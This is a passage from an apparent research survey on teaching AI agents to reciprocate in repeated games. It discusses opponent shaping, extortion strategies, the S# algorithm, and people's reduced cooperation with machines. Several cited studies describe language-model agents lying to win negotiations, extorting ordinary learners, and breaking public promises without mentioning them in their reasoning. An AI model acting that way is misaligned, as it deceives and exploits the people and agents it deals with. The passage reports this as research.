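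In Coins, the Reciprocator taught an ordinary learner to prefer coins of its own colour, and both players earned positive rewards. M-FOS mostly prevented its partner from learning by reaching the coins first. It also needed far more experience, since each of its training episodes contained 16 ordinary games. Two Reciprocators together earned about 8 points in 32 steps. LOLA agents that had to estimate each other's parameters earned about 2, although the two results come from separate studies. Both Reciprocators also received the extra reward, which changed the game they were playing.

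Training the agents on sampled games revealed a flaw in the method. The Reciprocator taught an ordinary learner to cooperate, but then the Reciprocator's own cooperation rate rose and fell. Influence measures the difference from a partner's usual behaviour, so once the partner cooperated reliably, its cooperation no longer counted as help. The extra reward shrank, and the Reciprocator began to exploit its partner. This moved the balance in the partner's favour, so further harm lowered the Reciprocator's reward, and it went back to cooperating. Eccles and colleagues' learned measure also compares actions with expectations, so it could undervalue steady kindness in the same way.

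The designer must also choose how much weight to give the extra reward. If the weight is too low, the agent acts selfishly, and if it is too high, the agent may give up too much of its own reward to reciprocate. The agent doesn't need to know how its partner learns, but it must observe the partner's actions and rewards. A self-driving car can see whether a commuter waits, but it can only guess how much the commuter loses by waiting.

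### How exploitation can turn into cooperation

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, offer an explanation for why shaping agents cooperate with each other even though they exploit ordinary learners. Their explanation is based on extortion, a strategy in which an agent makes cooperation worthwhile for its partner but keeps the larger share of the gains.

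At the junction, an extorting car could follow these rules:

- after both waited, wait with probability 44/57, or 77%;
- after the commuter waited and the car did not, wait with probability 54/57, or 95%;
- after the commuter pushed in, never wait.

A commuter who always waits earns 24.2 points a round on average, and the car earns 31.4. The commuter can't do better than this in the long run, since always pushing in earns 17. A commuter who learns from reward will therefore tend to give in and wait, and the car earns more than the 30 points it would earn from mutual cooperation.

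If both cars extort, though, they will sooner or later both push in during the same round, and after that neither ever waits again. Each would do better by cooperating more, so continued learning moves both away from extortion.

In experiments by Meulemans and colleagues, learning-aware agents, which take their partner's learning into account, extorted ordinary learners. When two that had learned to extort trained against each other, they became cooperative. But learning-aware agents that trained only with their own kind from the beginning kept defecting against each other. To learn to cooperate, they needed a mixed group, in which ordinary learners gave them an incentive to stop constantly defecting and other learning-aware agents gave them an incentive to stop extorting.

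This also explains LOLA's success. A LOLA agent simulates its partner's learning, starting from the partner's actual policy. If it simulates only a few learning steps, the simulated partner still resembles another LOLA agent, and the pair learns to cooperate. When Meulemans and colleagues made the agents simulate many steps, the simulated partner became more like an ordinary learner, and the agents tried to extort each other.

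Their own method avoids LOLA's complicated derivatives. The partner plays B games in parallel, learns from all of them, and then plays the next batch. The agent remembers what happened across batches, so it can observe the partner changing. The training procedure gives each action credit equal to

(agent's remaining reward in the current game) / B + average reward per game in all later batches.

An action directly affects only the current game, but it can affect every later game through the partner's learning. M-FOS gives the current game too much weight, and in the same experiment its agents ended up defecting.

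The researchers also used a two-player version of Cleanup. Their agents got ordinary learners to do more of the cleaning and zap the agents less. The learners earned more than they did with agents trained by the other methods, even though they did more than their share of the work. The new agents divided the cleaning more fairly when they played with each other.

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) showed that a much simpler procedure can produce the same effect. They trained sequence models, which are networks that choose each action based on the whole game so far. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a randomly generated player that reacted only to the previous round. The agents were not told which kind of partner they had.

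To score well, an agent had to work out its partner's strategy and adapt within a single 100-round game, without any change to its network. The researchers tested the consequences one step at a time:

1. Agents that trained only with the random players learned to find the best response to each one during the game.
2. The researchers froze one of these agents and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort it.
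3. When two extorting agents trained against each other, both became more cooperative.

In the full training mix, agents learned to cooperate under two algorithms, one of them a standard method that uses only the agent's own reward. Cooperation disappeared if the researchers removed the random players or told each agent who its partner was. An agent that already knows its partner has no need to adapt during the game, so others can't extort it.

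This is an easy way to get cooperation, but that cooperation is weak evidence of reciprocity. The best response to a player who always cooperates is to always defect, so an agent that has learned to find best responses will exploit such a player and cooperate with partners that can punish defection.

### Training language models

Language models pick up some tendency to cooperate from human text and later training, but reinforcement learning can remove it. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families against copies of themselves, rewarding each copy only for its own score. The models ended up greedy in all three games.

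The researchers then used Advantage Alignment, a method that Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, had developed for small networks. The advantage of an action is how much better it turned out for a player than that player's average in the same situation. Let A₁(t) be the agent's advantage at step t, A₂(t) the partner's, and γ the discount factor. Ordinary training reinforces an action in proportion to A₁(t). Advantage Alignment uses

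A₁(t) + βγ·A₂(t)·Σ γ^(t−k)·A₁(k), summed over all earlier steps k.

The sum measures how well things have recently gone for the agent, and β weights the added term. Training reinforces actions that help the partner if things have gone well, and actions that harm the partner if they have gone badly. As in the Reciprocator, the term multiplies past treatment by present influence. However, the sum doesn't separate the partner's effect on the agent from the effect of the agent's own choices.

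Suppose a car at the junction waits half the time and the commuter is waiting. If the car waits too, it earns 3.5 points less than its average, while the commuter earns 15 more than theirs. Let βγ be 0.5. If the sum of the car's past advantages is +1, waiting gets a value of −3.5 + 0.5 × 15 × 1 = 4, and training makes waiting more likely. If the sum is −1, the value is −11, and training makes waiting less likely.

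The hardest test was a negotiation game called Trust-and-Split. In each round, each player receives a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. The players exchange messages, then both propose how many coins to take. They do best over time by telling the truth and letting the player with the winning hand take all the coins, but each can gain in the short run by lying or taking too many. The table shows average points per round for models based on Qwen-2.5-7B.

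| Pairing | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy with greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Trained on shared reward, with its own kind | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Trained on shared reward, with greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment, with its own kind | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment, with greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment, with shared-reward model | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Shared reward produced the most cooperation but no protection against exploitation. Models playing against Advantage Alignment did better by cooperating, with a cooperative model earning 37.1 points and a greedy one 30.0. The last row shows a remaining fault, since the Advantage Alignment model took more than its share from a partner that cooperated unconditionally.

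Piche and colleagues also trained new models to beat fixed ones. A model trained against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model running with little reasoning, learned to take most of the points. It sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, and the larger model accepted this. A model trained against a fixed Advantage Alignment model learned to cooperate. Prompting an untrained model to reciprocate worked in the Prisoner's Dilemma but not in the two negotiation games.

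Training was unreliable. Two of eight runs ended in greedy play, and all three runs with another model, Olmo 3 7B, broke down under the same settings. Models also needed to practice against earlier versions of themselves. Without this, their average score in the second negotiation game fell from 111 to 83, about what greedy players scored. Training also requires access to the partner's rewards, although the trained model can play without any private information about its partner.

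A language model that influences what its partner learns can exploit that partner instead of reciprocating. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained one small model to maximise its reward over several of its partner's learning steps. In a Prisoner's Dilemma where two ordinary learners earned 1 point each per round, the shaping model earned 3.96 and its partner 0.10. At first it cooperated often enough to keep its partner cooperating, then it gradually stopped. The pair reached mutual cooperation only when the researchers changed the shaping model's payoffs so that mutual cooperation was its best outcome.

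### Which methods produce reciprocity

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) distinguishes reciprocators from agents that cooperate with everyone by comparing how often a model cooperates after its partner cooperates and after its partner defects. It classes a model as a strict reciprocator if the first rate is above 60% and the second is below 10%. The extorting car would count as a strict reciprocator, because it waits at least 77% of the time after the commuter waits and never after the commuter pushes in. A designer should therefore also check how much a steady cooperator earns, which with that car is 24.2 points a round instead of 30.

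By that standard, the methods differ as follows.

| Method | What training requires | What agents learned |
|---|---|---|
| Matching helpfulness (Eccles) | Partner's observations and actions, and equivalent roles | Reciprocity, with weaker evidence for the learned measure |
| Random reward sharing (Baker) | Control of all training agents' rewards; millions of games in complex settings | Reciprocity towards fixed cooperators and defectors |
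| LOLA (Foerster) | Partner's parameters, rewards and learning rule; batches of 4,000 games when sampling | Mostly tit-for-tat with copies; a larger share with ordinary learners |
| Reciprocators (Zhou) | Partner's actions and rewards | Reciprocity, with periods of exploitation |
| Learning-aware training (Meulemans) | Repeated observation of partners as they learn | Cooperation with similar agents; extortion of ordinary learners |
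| Varied partners (Weis) | A wide range of simulated partners | High cooperation with similar agents; best responses to fixed players |
| Advantage Alignment (Piche) | Partner's rewards and earlier versions of the agent | Reciprocity in most runs, with some exploitation of cooperators |

None of these experiments included people. A designer can't observe a commuter's rewards or restart their learning, so most of these methods would have to train the car with simulated commuters first. The policy it learned would depend on how closely the simulated commuters resembled real ones. A person also has far less time to learn from the car's responses than a program that plays thousands of games does.

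## Making the agent fast and understandable enough for people

A commuter who meets the same self-driving car every morning will probably have an opinion of it within a week or two. Most learning algorithms would still be acting almost at random by then. In *Learning in Repeated Games* (2014), Ishowo-Oloko, Crandall and colleagues say that an experimenter can reasonably ask people to play about 100 rounds at most. Kasberger and colleagues, who compared Q-learners with people, trained the Q-learners until their policies had stayed the same for 100 million rounds.

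Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues let eight algorithms play copies of themselves in a Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual cooperation paid 0.60, mutual defection 0.20 and random play 0.45 on average. Five of them earned between 0.40 and 0.45 for well over 100 rounds, no better than random play. Two quickly learned to defect. Only one, S++, reached mutual cooperation within 100 rounds.

People also have trouble reading an agent's intentions from its moves. If the car pushes in on Tuesday, the commuter can't tell from that move alone whether it made a mistake, retaliated for something on Monday, tried an experiment, or stopped waiting for good. Crandall (2014), in *Towards Minimizing Disappointment in Repeated Games*, blamed this kind of confusion for the poor results of algorithms that learn by trying one strategy after another. Their behaviour changed so often that partners couldn't work out how to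 coordinate with them.

*On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) proves that no learner can reliably learn to cooperate with all partners that adapt, even if each partner would cooperate with some fixed strategy. For example, if a partner responds to any defection by defecting forever, a learner that defects once as an experiment permanently loses its cooperation. A designer therefore has to guess what kinds of partner the agent will meet and prepare it for them before the first round.

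### Starting with ready-made strategies

Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018), in *Cooperating with machines*, did this with an algorithm called S# (pronounced "S sharp"). It adds messages to S++, which had done best in their tournament of 25 algorithms. S# works as follows:

1. Compute a set of strategies from a description of the game.
2. Estimate each strategy's potential, which is the highest average payoff the agent can expect from it.
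3. Drop the strategies whose potential is below the aspiration level, the payoff per round that the agent currently treats as achievable.
4. Among the rest, keep those that fit the partner's latest proposal. If none of them fits, ignore the proposal.
5. Choose one strategy and follow it for m rounds.
6. Adjust the aspiration level and return to step 2.

To build the set, the algorithm first looks for deals that the two players could make. It finds the joint plan that maximises

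ω × agent's payoff + (1 − ω) × partner's payoff

for several values of ω between 0 and 1. With the junction payoffs (37, 30, 17 and 0), ω = 0.5 leads to both drivers waiting, for 30 points each. At ω = 0.9, the car pushes in while the commuter waits, for 37 and 0, and at ω = 0.1 the roles are reversed. The algorithm also considers alternating between two of these plans.

Some of the resulting deals are unfair. Alternating between mutual waiting and exploitation by the car would give the car an average of 33.5 points a round and the commuter 15. The commuter has no reason to accept that, since always pushing in guarantees at least 17. But with Axelrod's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the same alternation gives averages of 4 and 1.5, and a partner who can guarantee only 1 alone might accept it.

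S# retains five deals and makes two strategies from each. One follows the deal. The other also punishes a partner who breaks it, until the partner has earned less since the breach than they would have by keeping the deal. At the junction, one round of punishment is enough, because 37 + 17 = 54 is less than 2 × 30 = 60. S# also has a strategy that maximises its worst-case payoff, a strategy that Crandall and colleagues call preventative, and a simple learner that looks for the best response to the partner's recent behaviour.

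In Crandall's original version of S++, the potential of a strategy for leading the partner is what the agent earns if the partner responds in its own best interest. A strategy for going along with the partner's plan has a potential of zero unless the partner seems to be following that plan. The aspiration level starts at the highest potential in the set, so the agent tries the most promising strategies first and considers the others only if those earn too little. Because the agent starts with fewer strategies, its early behaviour is also easier to predict.

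After each period of m rounds, the agent updates its aspiration:

new aspiration = λ^m × old aspiration + (1 − λ^m) × R,

where R is its average payoff over those rounds, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the aspiration moves. Suppose λ^m is 0.8 and the aspiration is 30, but both drivers have been pushing in and earning 17. The new aspiration is 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 17 = 27.4. After another period like this, it is 25.3. A poor deal in which the drivers take turns exploiting each other, worth 18.5 points to each, would qualify only after ten such periods.

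The agent thus holds out for cooperation for quite a long time. With λ = 0.99, the value in Crandall's simulations, the fall from 30 to 27.4 takes about 22 rounds. Holding out this long hurts the agent when its partner won't change its behavior. When Crandall added the same filter to another algorithm, EEE, it did worse than the unfiltered version in the first 100 rounds against a bullying partner, because it wasted time on strategies that seemed promising but didn't work.

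Crandall also used aspirations because minimising regret, as many algorithms do, can miss the gains from cooperation. Regret compares the agent's payoff with what another strategy would have earned against the moves the partner actually made. Suppose an agent defects against tit-for-tat for 20 rounds. It earns 37 points in the first round and 17 in each of the other 19, an average of 18. Tit-for-tat defected in those 19 rounds, and cooperating against the same moves would have earned even less, so the agent has no regret. But if it had cooperated throughout, tit-for-tat would have cooperated too, and the agent would have averaged 30. Crandall calls the missing 12 points "disappointment". An agent can't calculate its disappointment during a game with an unknown partner, but a falling aspiration at least makes it try other strategies.

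### Turning a strategy into messages

S# communicates through cheap talk, meaning messages that bind nobody and whose sending does not directly change anyone's payoff. In a single round at the junction, such messages should be useless. The car does better if the commuter waits, whatever the car itself means to do, so it would promise to wait in any case and the commuter would learn nothing from the promise. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) explains in its review of the theory that cheap talk can carry information when the players' interests are sufficiently aligned. Repetition brings the drivers' interests closer together because both prefer lasting cooperation to lasting conflict, and a message can help them settle on one of the many possible equilibria.

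The algorithm attaches a small state machine to each strategy. The state machine lists the situations the strategy can be in, with a message for each move between them. The table shows the main messages for a strategy that offers a deal and punishes anyone who breaks it.

| Event | Message |
|---|---|
| The strategy starts | Proposes the deal and threatens punishment for breaking it |
| The partner keeps to the deal | Praises the partner |
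| The partner breaks the deal | Complains |
| The partner has gained by breaking it | Announces punishment |
| Punishment is under way | Gloats over the partner's losses |
| Punishment ends | Forgives the partner and proposes the deal again |

S#'s messages were blunt; Neuroscience News quotes "Sweet. We are getting rich!" and "You will pay for that!" Because the messages refer only to deals, fairness and punishment, they work in any game. In games where a plan consists of many moves, S# sends a general message such as "Let's cooperate" and leaves the details to the partner.

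S#'s messages and moves come from the same strategy, so its proposals normally describe what it is about to do. It may later switch strategies, but it usually carried out the plans it proposed.

Listening to proposals gives a partner a new way to exploit the agent. The partner could propose mutual cooperation before every round and then defect, and an agent that considered the proposal good enough would keep accepting it. S# therefore pays less attention to partners who break their own proposals. It also stops sending messages to partners who repeatedly ignore its proposals, partly because honest announcements give a hostile partner useful information.

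### Experiments with people

Crandall and colleagues ran three studies in which 220 people played 472 repeated games. They counted a round as mutual cooperation if both players followed the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two players' gains over what each could secure alone. At the junction, the solution is for both drivers to wait, because each then gets 30 points, 13 more than the 17 each could secure alone.

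In the first study, people played four games of at least 50 rounds with S++, which sent no messages. People and S++ reached mutual cooperation in under 30% of rounds. People didn't cooperate consistently with each other either, and S++ earned about as much playing with people as other people did. This appears to be the experiment that Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues reported in 2014, with 58 participants, almost all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers.

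Another study used a game in which two players take turns picking from nine blocks until each has three. According to an earlier version of the paper (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2017), the best set earned 40 points and left the other player with 10. Players averaged 25 points each if they took turns getting the best set, compared with 18 each if they took sets of equal value in every round. An early form of S# earned considerably more when playing with people if it could send them messages, even though it ignored their replies.

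The last study had 66 participants and three games: the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken, and the Alternator Game, in which players do best by taking turns getting the highest payoff. A computer interface hid whether the partner was a person or a machine, and in some games both players could send messages from the same fixed list. Messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation between two people and between a person and S#. S# without messages is identical to S++, so comparing games with and without messages isolates the effect of communication well.

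Participants rated S# about as highly as human partners for intelligence, clear intentions and useful messages, and they mistook it for a person about as often as they correctly identified human partners as people. But with only 36 pairings of each kind, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. S# sent more threats and hostile remarks than people did, and less praise.

*How AI Wins Friends and Influences People in Repeated Games* (Oudah, Rahwan and colleagues, 2018) examined which messages matter by giving two algorithms, S# and EEE#, four styles: polite, factual, rude and silent. EEE# is more lenient than S# and chooses differently among the same ready-made strategies. Each of 96 participants played four 50-round games against one of the algorithms, meeting a different style each time.

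All three talking styles, including the rude one, won more cooperation and more points than the silent one, though rudeness didn't make the agent more popular. The polite and factual styles did equally well on every measure, so people seem to have needed clear information more than compliments.

In a follow-up with 48 participants, Oudah and colleagues removed the polite agent's messages about plans and its ability to understand the partner's proposals. It then did no better than a silent agent. Since they removed both abilities at once, the follow-up can't separate their effects. Sending messages seems to matter, because the silent agents in the first study could understand proposals and still did poorly.

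The same experiment suggests that people may accept an agent that retaliates by withholding cooperation, if it explains why without insulting them. After a partner exploited it, S# defected in the next round 76% of the time, compared with 27% for EEE#. As a result, S# earned more than EEE# did, and its partners earned less. Yet when the two algorithms were polite or factual, participants rated them about equally and were about as willing to play again with either. The silent and rude versions of S# were unpopular.

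### Why pairs of machines did best

Two copies of S# cooperated more than two people did or a person and S# did. Even without messages, S# pairs cooperated as often as the other pairs did with messages. Crandall and colleagues attribute this to two habits.

One trait of S# is loyalty. It rarely defected after two consecutive rounds of mutual cooperation. Its payoff met its aspiration, so it usually kept the same strategy. Many people did defect at that point, and nearly all of them earned less as a result.

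The other is keeping promises. Many participants proposed or agreed to a plan and then did something else. S# seldom did this, because its proposals came from the strategy it was already following.

Crandall and colleagues estimated how often pairs of people would have cooperated if everyone had been loyal and honest but had otherwise behaved as before. The result was close to the rate for two copies of S#. But people might have behaved differently with a reliable partner. Some would probably have trusted that partner more, and others would have taken advantage. The machine pairs also had an advantage unrelated to loyalty or honesty. Both sides had the same strategies and interpreted phrases the same way, so two agents from different manufacturers might not do as well.

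### How far the results reach

The experiments hid the partner's identity. A driverless car can't hide that it is a machine, and people often cooperate less when they know their partner is one. The studies also covered only two players at a time, and the three together used only five of the games that Crandall and colleagues selected to represent different kinds of conflict. The researchers had "some confidence" that the results would extend further, partly because S++ did well with other algorithms in many more games.

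The fixed phrases made communication unusually easy. In the last study, participants could send only messages that S# was designed to understand, so it never had to interpret a vague complaint or a joke.

S# also needs an accurate description of the game, including the partner's payoffs, and needs to see every move correctly. Suppose the commuter is late for work and gains 60 points by pushing in, while the car assumes the usual 37. The car punishes for one round and then forgives. The commuter earns 60 + 17 = 77 points over the two rounds, more than the 60 from waiting twice. It would have taken three rounds of punishment to make pushing in unprofitable.

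A more basic concern is that S# tries to maximise its own payoff. In simulated games of Chicken against a copy of itself, S++ first tried to bully its partner and turned to fair strategies only when that failed. It also learned to exploit weaker algorithms, and its built-in learner soon takes advantage of anyone who always cooperates. S# may remain loyal once cooperation is established, but people who don't stand up for themselves could do worse with it than with tit-for-tat.

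### What language models change

The first attempts to replace S#'s phrases came before today's chatbots. *Language Learning Using Models of Intentionality in Repeated Games with Cheap Talk* (Skaggs, 2022) introduced Llumi, an algorithm that combined a neural language model with a model of the players' intentions. Most such language models worked only from earlier text, which leaves out much of what matters in a game, such as who has just broken a deal. In a study with people, Llumi's messages were imperfect but suited the situation, even in games it hadn't trained on.

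Current language models largely remove the need for a fixed list. They can discuss a deal in ordinary words, understand an unexpected counterproposal, and start with a description of the situation instead of a table of payoffs. They don't need thousands of rounds to learn what cooperation is. But they lack S#'s built-in connection between message and move. A language model writes a promise and later chooses an action, and nothing in this procedure ensures that the action matches the promise. In the experiment by Anwar and Georgalos, GPT-5.2 mostly followed the rules it stated, but that was one model in one game.

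In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found much less consistency across games. Groups of five agents played six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced an action to the others, and then acted. The table shows each model's low and high rates of broken announcements in groups where all five agents used that model.

| Model | Low rate | High rate |
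|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% (Weakest Link) | 96.7% (Diner's Dilemma) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% (Weakest Link) | 61.9% (Volunteer's Dilemma) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2% (Tragedy of the Commons) | 98.6% (El Farol Bar) |

In Weakest Link, the group's reward depends on whoever makes the least effort, so the agents had good reason to coordinate honestly. In the Diner's Dilemma, the players split a restaurant bill equally. Each gains by ordering an expensive meal, but all do best if everyone orders a cheap one. GPT-5.2 announced cheap meals and ordered expensive ones, which earned every agent 2.00 points a round. Llama 4 Maverick broke its announcements just as often, but it announced expensive meals and ordered cheap ones, for an average of 2.99 points. Its false announcements didn't harm the group, but a partner who believed them might have defected in response.

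Some models became more honest with experience. Claude Opus 4.6 broke all its announcements in the first round of the Diner's Dilemma, 6% in the second, and between 12% and 28% after that. A person might already have lost trust after the first round. In mixed groups, some models treated announcements as commitments while others ignored them, and the resulting payoff differences lasted all ten rounds.

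A companion study, *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tested nine models in single rounds. The models departed from their public promises in 56.6% of cases, and most models usually did so without mentioning the promise in their written reasoning. This is weaker evidence about broken promises, because the researchers assigned the promises and the models faced no later rounds. Some of the departures also benefited the agent without hurting the group.

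Messages might steady an agent's behaviour regardless of their content. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* distinguishes the effect of strategic content from that of generic text. A designer can test whether the content matters by replacing the messages with irrelevant text of the same length. If cooperation stays the same, the agents weren't using their content.

A designer can restore the connection by letting a separate program choose the strategy, as in S#, and using the language model only to phrase proposals and interpret replies. The program also has to check each message against the strategy before sending it, because the model may add a promise that the strategy doesn't contain.

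Comparing a language model's private plan with its announcement would also catch many broken promises. In *When Agents Lie*, more than 90% of the broken promises in the games with the least reliable announcements were already in the private plan. But in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where one player must make a sacrifice or everyone loses, only 4.5% of GPT-5.2's broken promises appeared in its plan. The program would have to check the final action as well, and stop the car from pushing in after it has promised to wait, unless waiting has become unsafe.

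## Allowing for how people treat a machine partner

The machine penalty is the drop in people's cooperation when they believe their partner is a machine. The experiments with S# couldn't measure it, because they hid the partner's identity. If the penalty is large, a rule that sustains cooperation between two people may fail when a machine follows it.

The penalty has two likely causes, which call for different remedies. People may expect a machine to act selfishly, and it then has to show them that it cooperates. Or they may expect it to cooperate and feel free to take advantage of it, in which case extra kindness would make the problem worse.

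### Mistrust or exploitation

For *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) designed experiments to tell these causes apart. Participants in the United States played a game once, without exchanging messages, with either an anonymous person or an AI agent. The AI agents cooperated as often as people had in the same role, and the researchers told participants that the AI was being developed to reason much like people do.

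The clearest result came from the Trust game. The first player can end the game at once, leaving both players with 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player then chooses between 70 points each and 100 points for themselves with nothing for the first player. Second players already know that their partner has cooperated, so they don't have to guess what their partner will do. Among second players, 75% of those paired with a person chose the equal split, compared with 34% of those paired with an AI.

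| Game and role | Cooperated with a person / an AI | Expected a person / an AI to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 74% / 78% | 56% / 55% |
| Trust, second player | 75% / 34% | 79% / 83% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% / 36% | 59% / 52% |
| Chicken | 69% / 56% | 67% / 70% |
| Stag Hunt | 86% / 80% | 78% / 79% |

People cooperated less with machines than with other people mainly when defecting could earn them more points. Mistrust can't explain the gap, because people expected about as much cooperation from machines as from other people. A wish to beat the machine doesn't explain it well either. In the Stag Hunt, defecting against a cooperator puts a player ahead of the partner but earns fewer points than cooperating. In that game, people cooperated 86% of the time with other people and 80% with machines, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

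The researchers also invented a game in which one player gives up a safe payoff, with no chance of a higher one, to let the other choose between an equal split and taking everything. After this favour, 43% of participants shared with a person and 22% with an AI. Each group had only about 50 participants, but those who took everything from an AI also reported less guilt than those who took everything from a person. In *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) describe this pattern as reciprocity with unequal obligations, in which people expect the machine to cooperate but feel less bound to return the favour.

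If a second player repays trust with probability p, a first player who trusts earns 70p points on average, which beats the safe 30 points only if p is above 3/7, or about 43%. Trusting people who repay 75% of the time earns an average of 52.5 points, but a machine that trusted people who repay 34% of the time would average 23.8, less than the 30 it would get by never trusting anyone.

Players in these games had no future rounds with their partners and could not talk to them. The AI's earnings also benefited nobody, and von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023), in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, found that people reciprocate more when they know a human receives the machine's earnings.

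The penalty also depends on where the participants live. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, repeated two of the games with 600 people in Japan. In the Trust game, 66% of second players repaid a person and 56% repaid an AI, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 41% cooperated with a person and 42% with an AI. At a repayment rate of 56%, a machine that trusts earns 39.2 points on average, so the same policy would gain points with the Japanese participants but lose points with the American ones.

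Guilt may be part of the reason. On a scale from 0 to 6, Japanese participants who had exploited an AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on average, compared with 0.7 for Americans. But the study doesn't rule out a machine penalty in Japan. If the true gap there is as large as the one observed, a study of this size had only a 23% chance of detecting it. It is safer to conclude that the penalty in the Trust game was smaller in Japan than in the United States. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the difference between the two countries wasn't significant.

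An earlier experiment, reported in *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion* (De Melo and Terada, 2019), found that people in both Japan and the United States sometimes cooperated less when told their partner was a machine. The 945 participants played 20 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with a tit-for-tat program that opened with defection and had a virtual face. The researchers told some participants that the partner was a person and others that it was a machine. When the face suggested a culture other than the participant's own, people cooperated in 41% of rounds with a supposed person and 34% with a supposed machine. There was no such gap when the face matched the participant's culture, or when it showed joy after mutual cooperation and regret after exploiting the participant.

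### Repeated play without conversation

Playing repeatedly with the same partner should help, because a machine can then respond to exploitation. Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) tested this with 698 people in *Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency-Efficiency Tradeoff in Human-Machine Cooperation*. Each person played at least 50 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, either with another person or with S++, the version of S# that sends no messages. The researchers told about half the participants the truth about their partner and misled the rest. As Yasseri and colleagues explain, this design separates the effect of a partner's behavior from the effect of what people believe the partner is.

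People cooperated in 46% of rounds with S++ and 41% with other people, because cooperation between people declined during the game while cooperation with S++ stayed steady. But people cooperated less when they believed their partner was a machine, whether or not it was one. Disclosing that S++ was a machine reduced cooperation by about 10 percentage points, enough to cancel its advantage over human partners.

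In the second and third rounds, people were less likely to cooperate with a supposed machine than with a supposed person that had made the same moves. This gap, which wasn't significant in the first round, lasted through the rest of the 50 rounds. People lost out too, since those who cooperated more with S++ tended to earn more.

S++ also adapted to how people treated it. Its aspiration level fell when people defected, and fell further when they knew it was a machine. This lower aspiration level made S++ less likely to try for mutual cooperation. Any agent that bases its expectations on people's behavior could likewise become less cooperative when people are reluctant to cooperate with it.

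Advice didn't solve the problem. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues told another 190 participants that, according to the data, people do better when they treat the machine like a human. These participants behaved much like those who hadn't received the advice.

In *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025) tried incentives instead. Nearly 2,000 people played 20 rounds in groups of four. In each round, players decided how many tokens to put into a common pool, which the researchers multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. Each contributed token returned 0.4 tokens to every player, so the contributor lost 0.6 and the other three gained 1.2 in total. All the players were people, but in some groups the researchers told participants that the other three were machines. The table shows how much less people contributed in those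 groups.

| What players could see or do after each round | Machine penalty in tokens (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| See only the group's result | 2.4 to 4.0 |
| See each player's contribution | 1.5 to 5.8 |
| See contributions and pay to reward others | 2.2 to 5.9 |
| See contributions and pay to punish others | 1.0 to 4.2 |
| See contributions and pay to reward or punish others | −1.5 to 2.3 |

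Rewards or punishments alone raised contributions but did not remove the gap. Only the combination did, which the researchers had not predicted. They offer a tentative explanation. When only rewards were available, people who believed they were playing with machines reduced their contributions after receiving two or three rewards, as if testing how little they could give and still get rewarded. This pattern disappeared when others could also punish. Players used only 2% to 4% of their opportunities to punish, so the possibility of punishment probably mattered more than punishment itself.

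The gap closed partly because contributions fell in the groups that knew they were all human. Their contributions were about 1 token lower with the combination than with rewards or punishments alone, although that difference wasn't significant, while contributions in the groups with supposed machines were 1.8 tokens higher. More cooperation with supposed machines therefore accounts for only about two-thirds of the change in the gap.

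In *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms*, Makovi, Sargsyan and colleagues (2023) found that people believe programming makes bots behave as if they wanted money, though they don't think bots feel that desire. This may help explain why people respond to rewards and punishments from machines, which have no use for tokens.

In a two-player game, a reciprocating agent can reward its partner by returning cooperation and punish its partner by withholding it. S++ did both, yet the penalty remained. People may have had trouble telling its punishments from ordinary selfishness, whereas Makovi and colleagues' participants rewarded and punished each other through separate actions after each round.

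### Fair agents and broken promises

Language models can explain themselves, which might remove that confusion. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, tested this in a Prisoner's Dilemma with 1,152 students in China. They built agents on GPT-4, an older model, and gave each one of three personas:

- Cooperative agents tried to help their partner and maximise the joint outcome.
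- Selfish agents tried to maximise their own payoff.
- Fair agents balanced their own interest against the collective one, with slightly more weight on their own.

The instructions didn't tell any of the agents to cooperate or defect. Each student played ten rounds, exchanging two messages with their partner before each one. When students knew whether their partners were people or machines, they cooperated about as often with fair agents as with other people. They cooperated significantly less with selfish agents, which usually defected, and with cooperative agents, which almost never defected.

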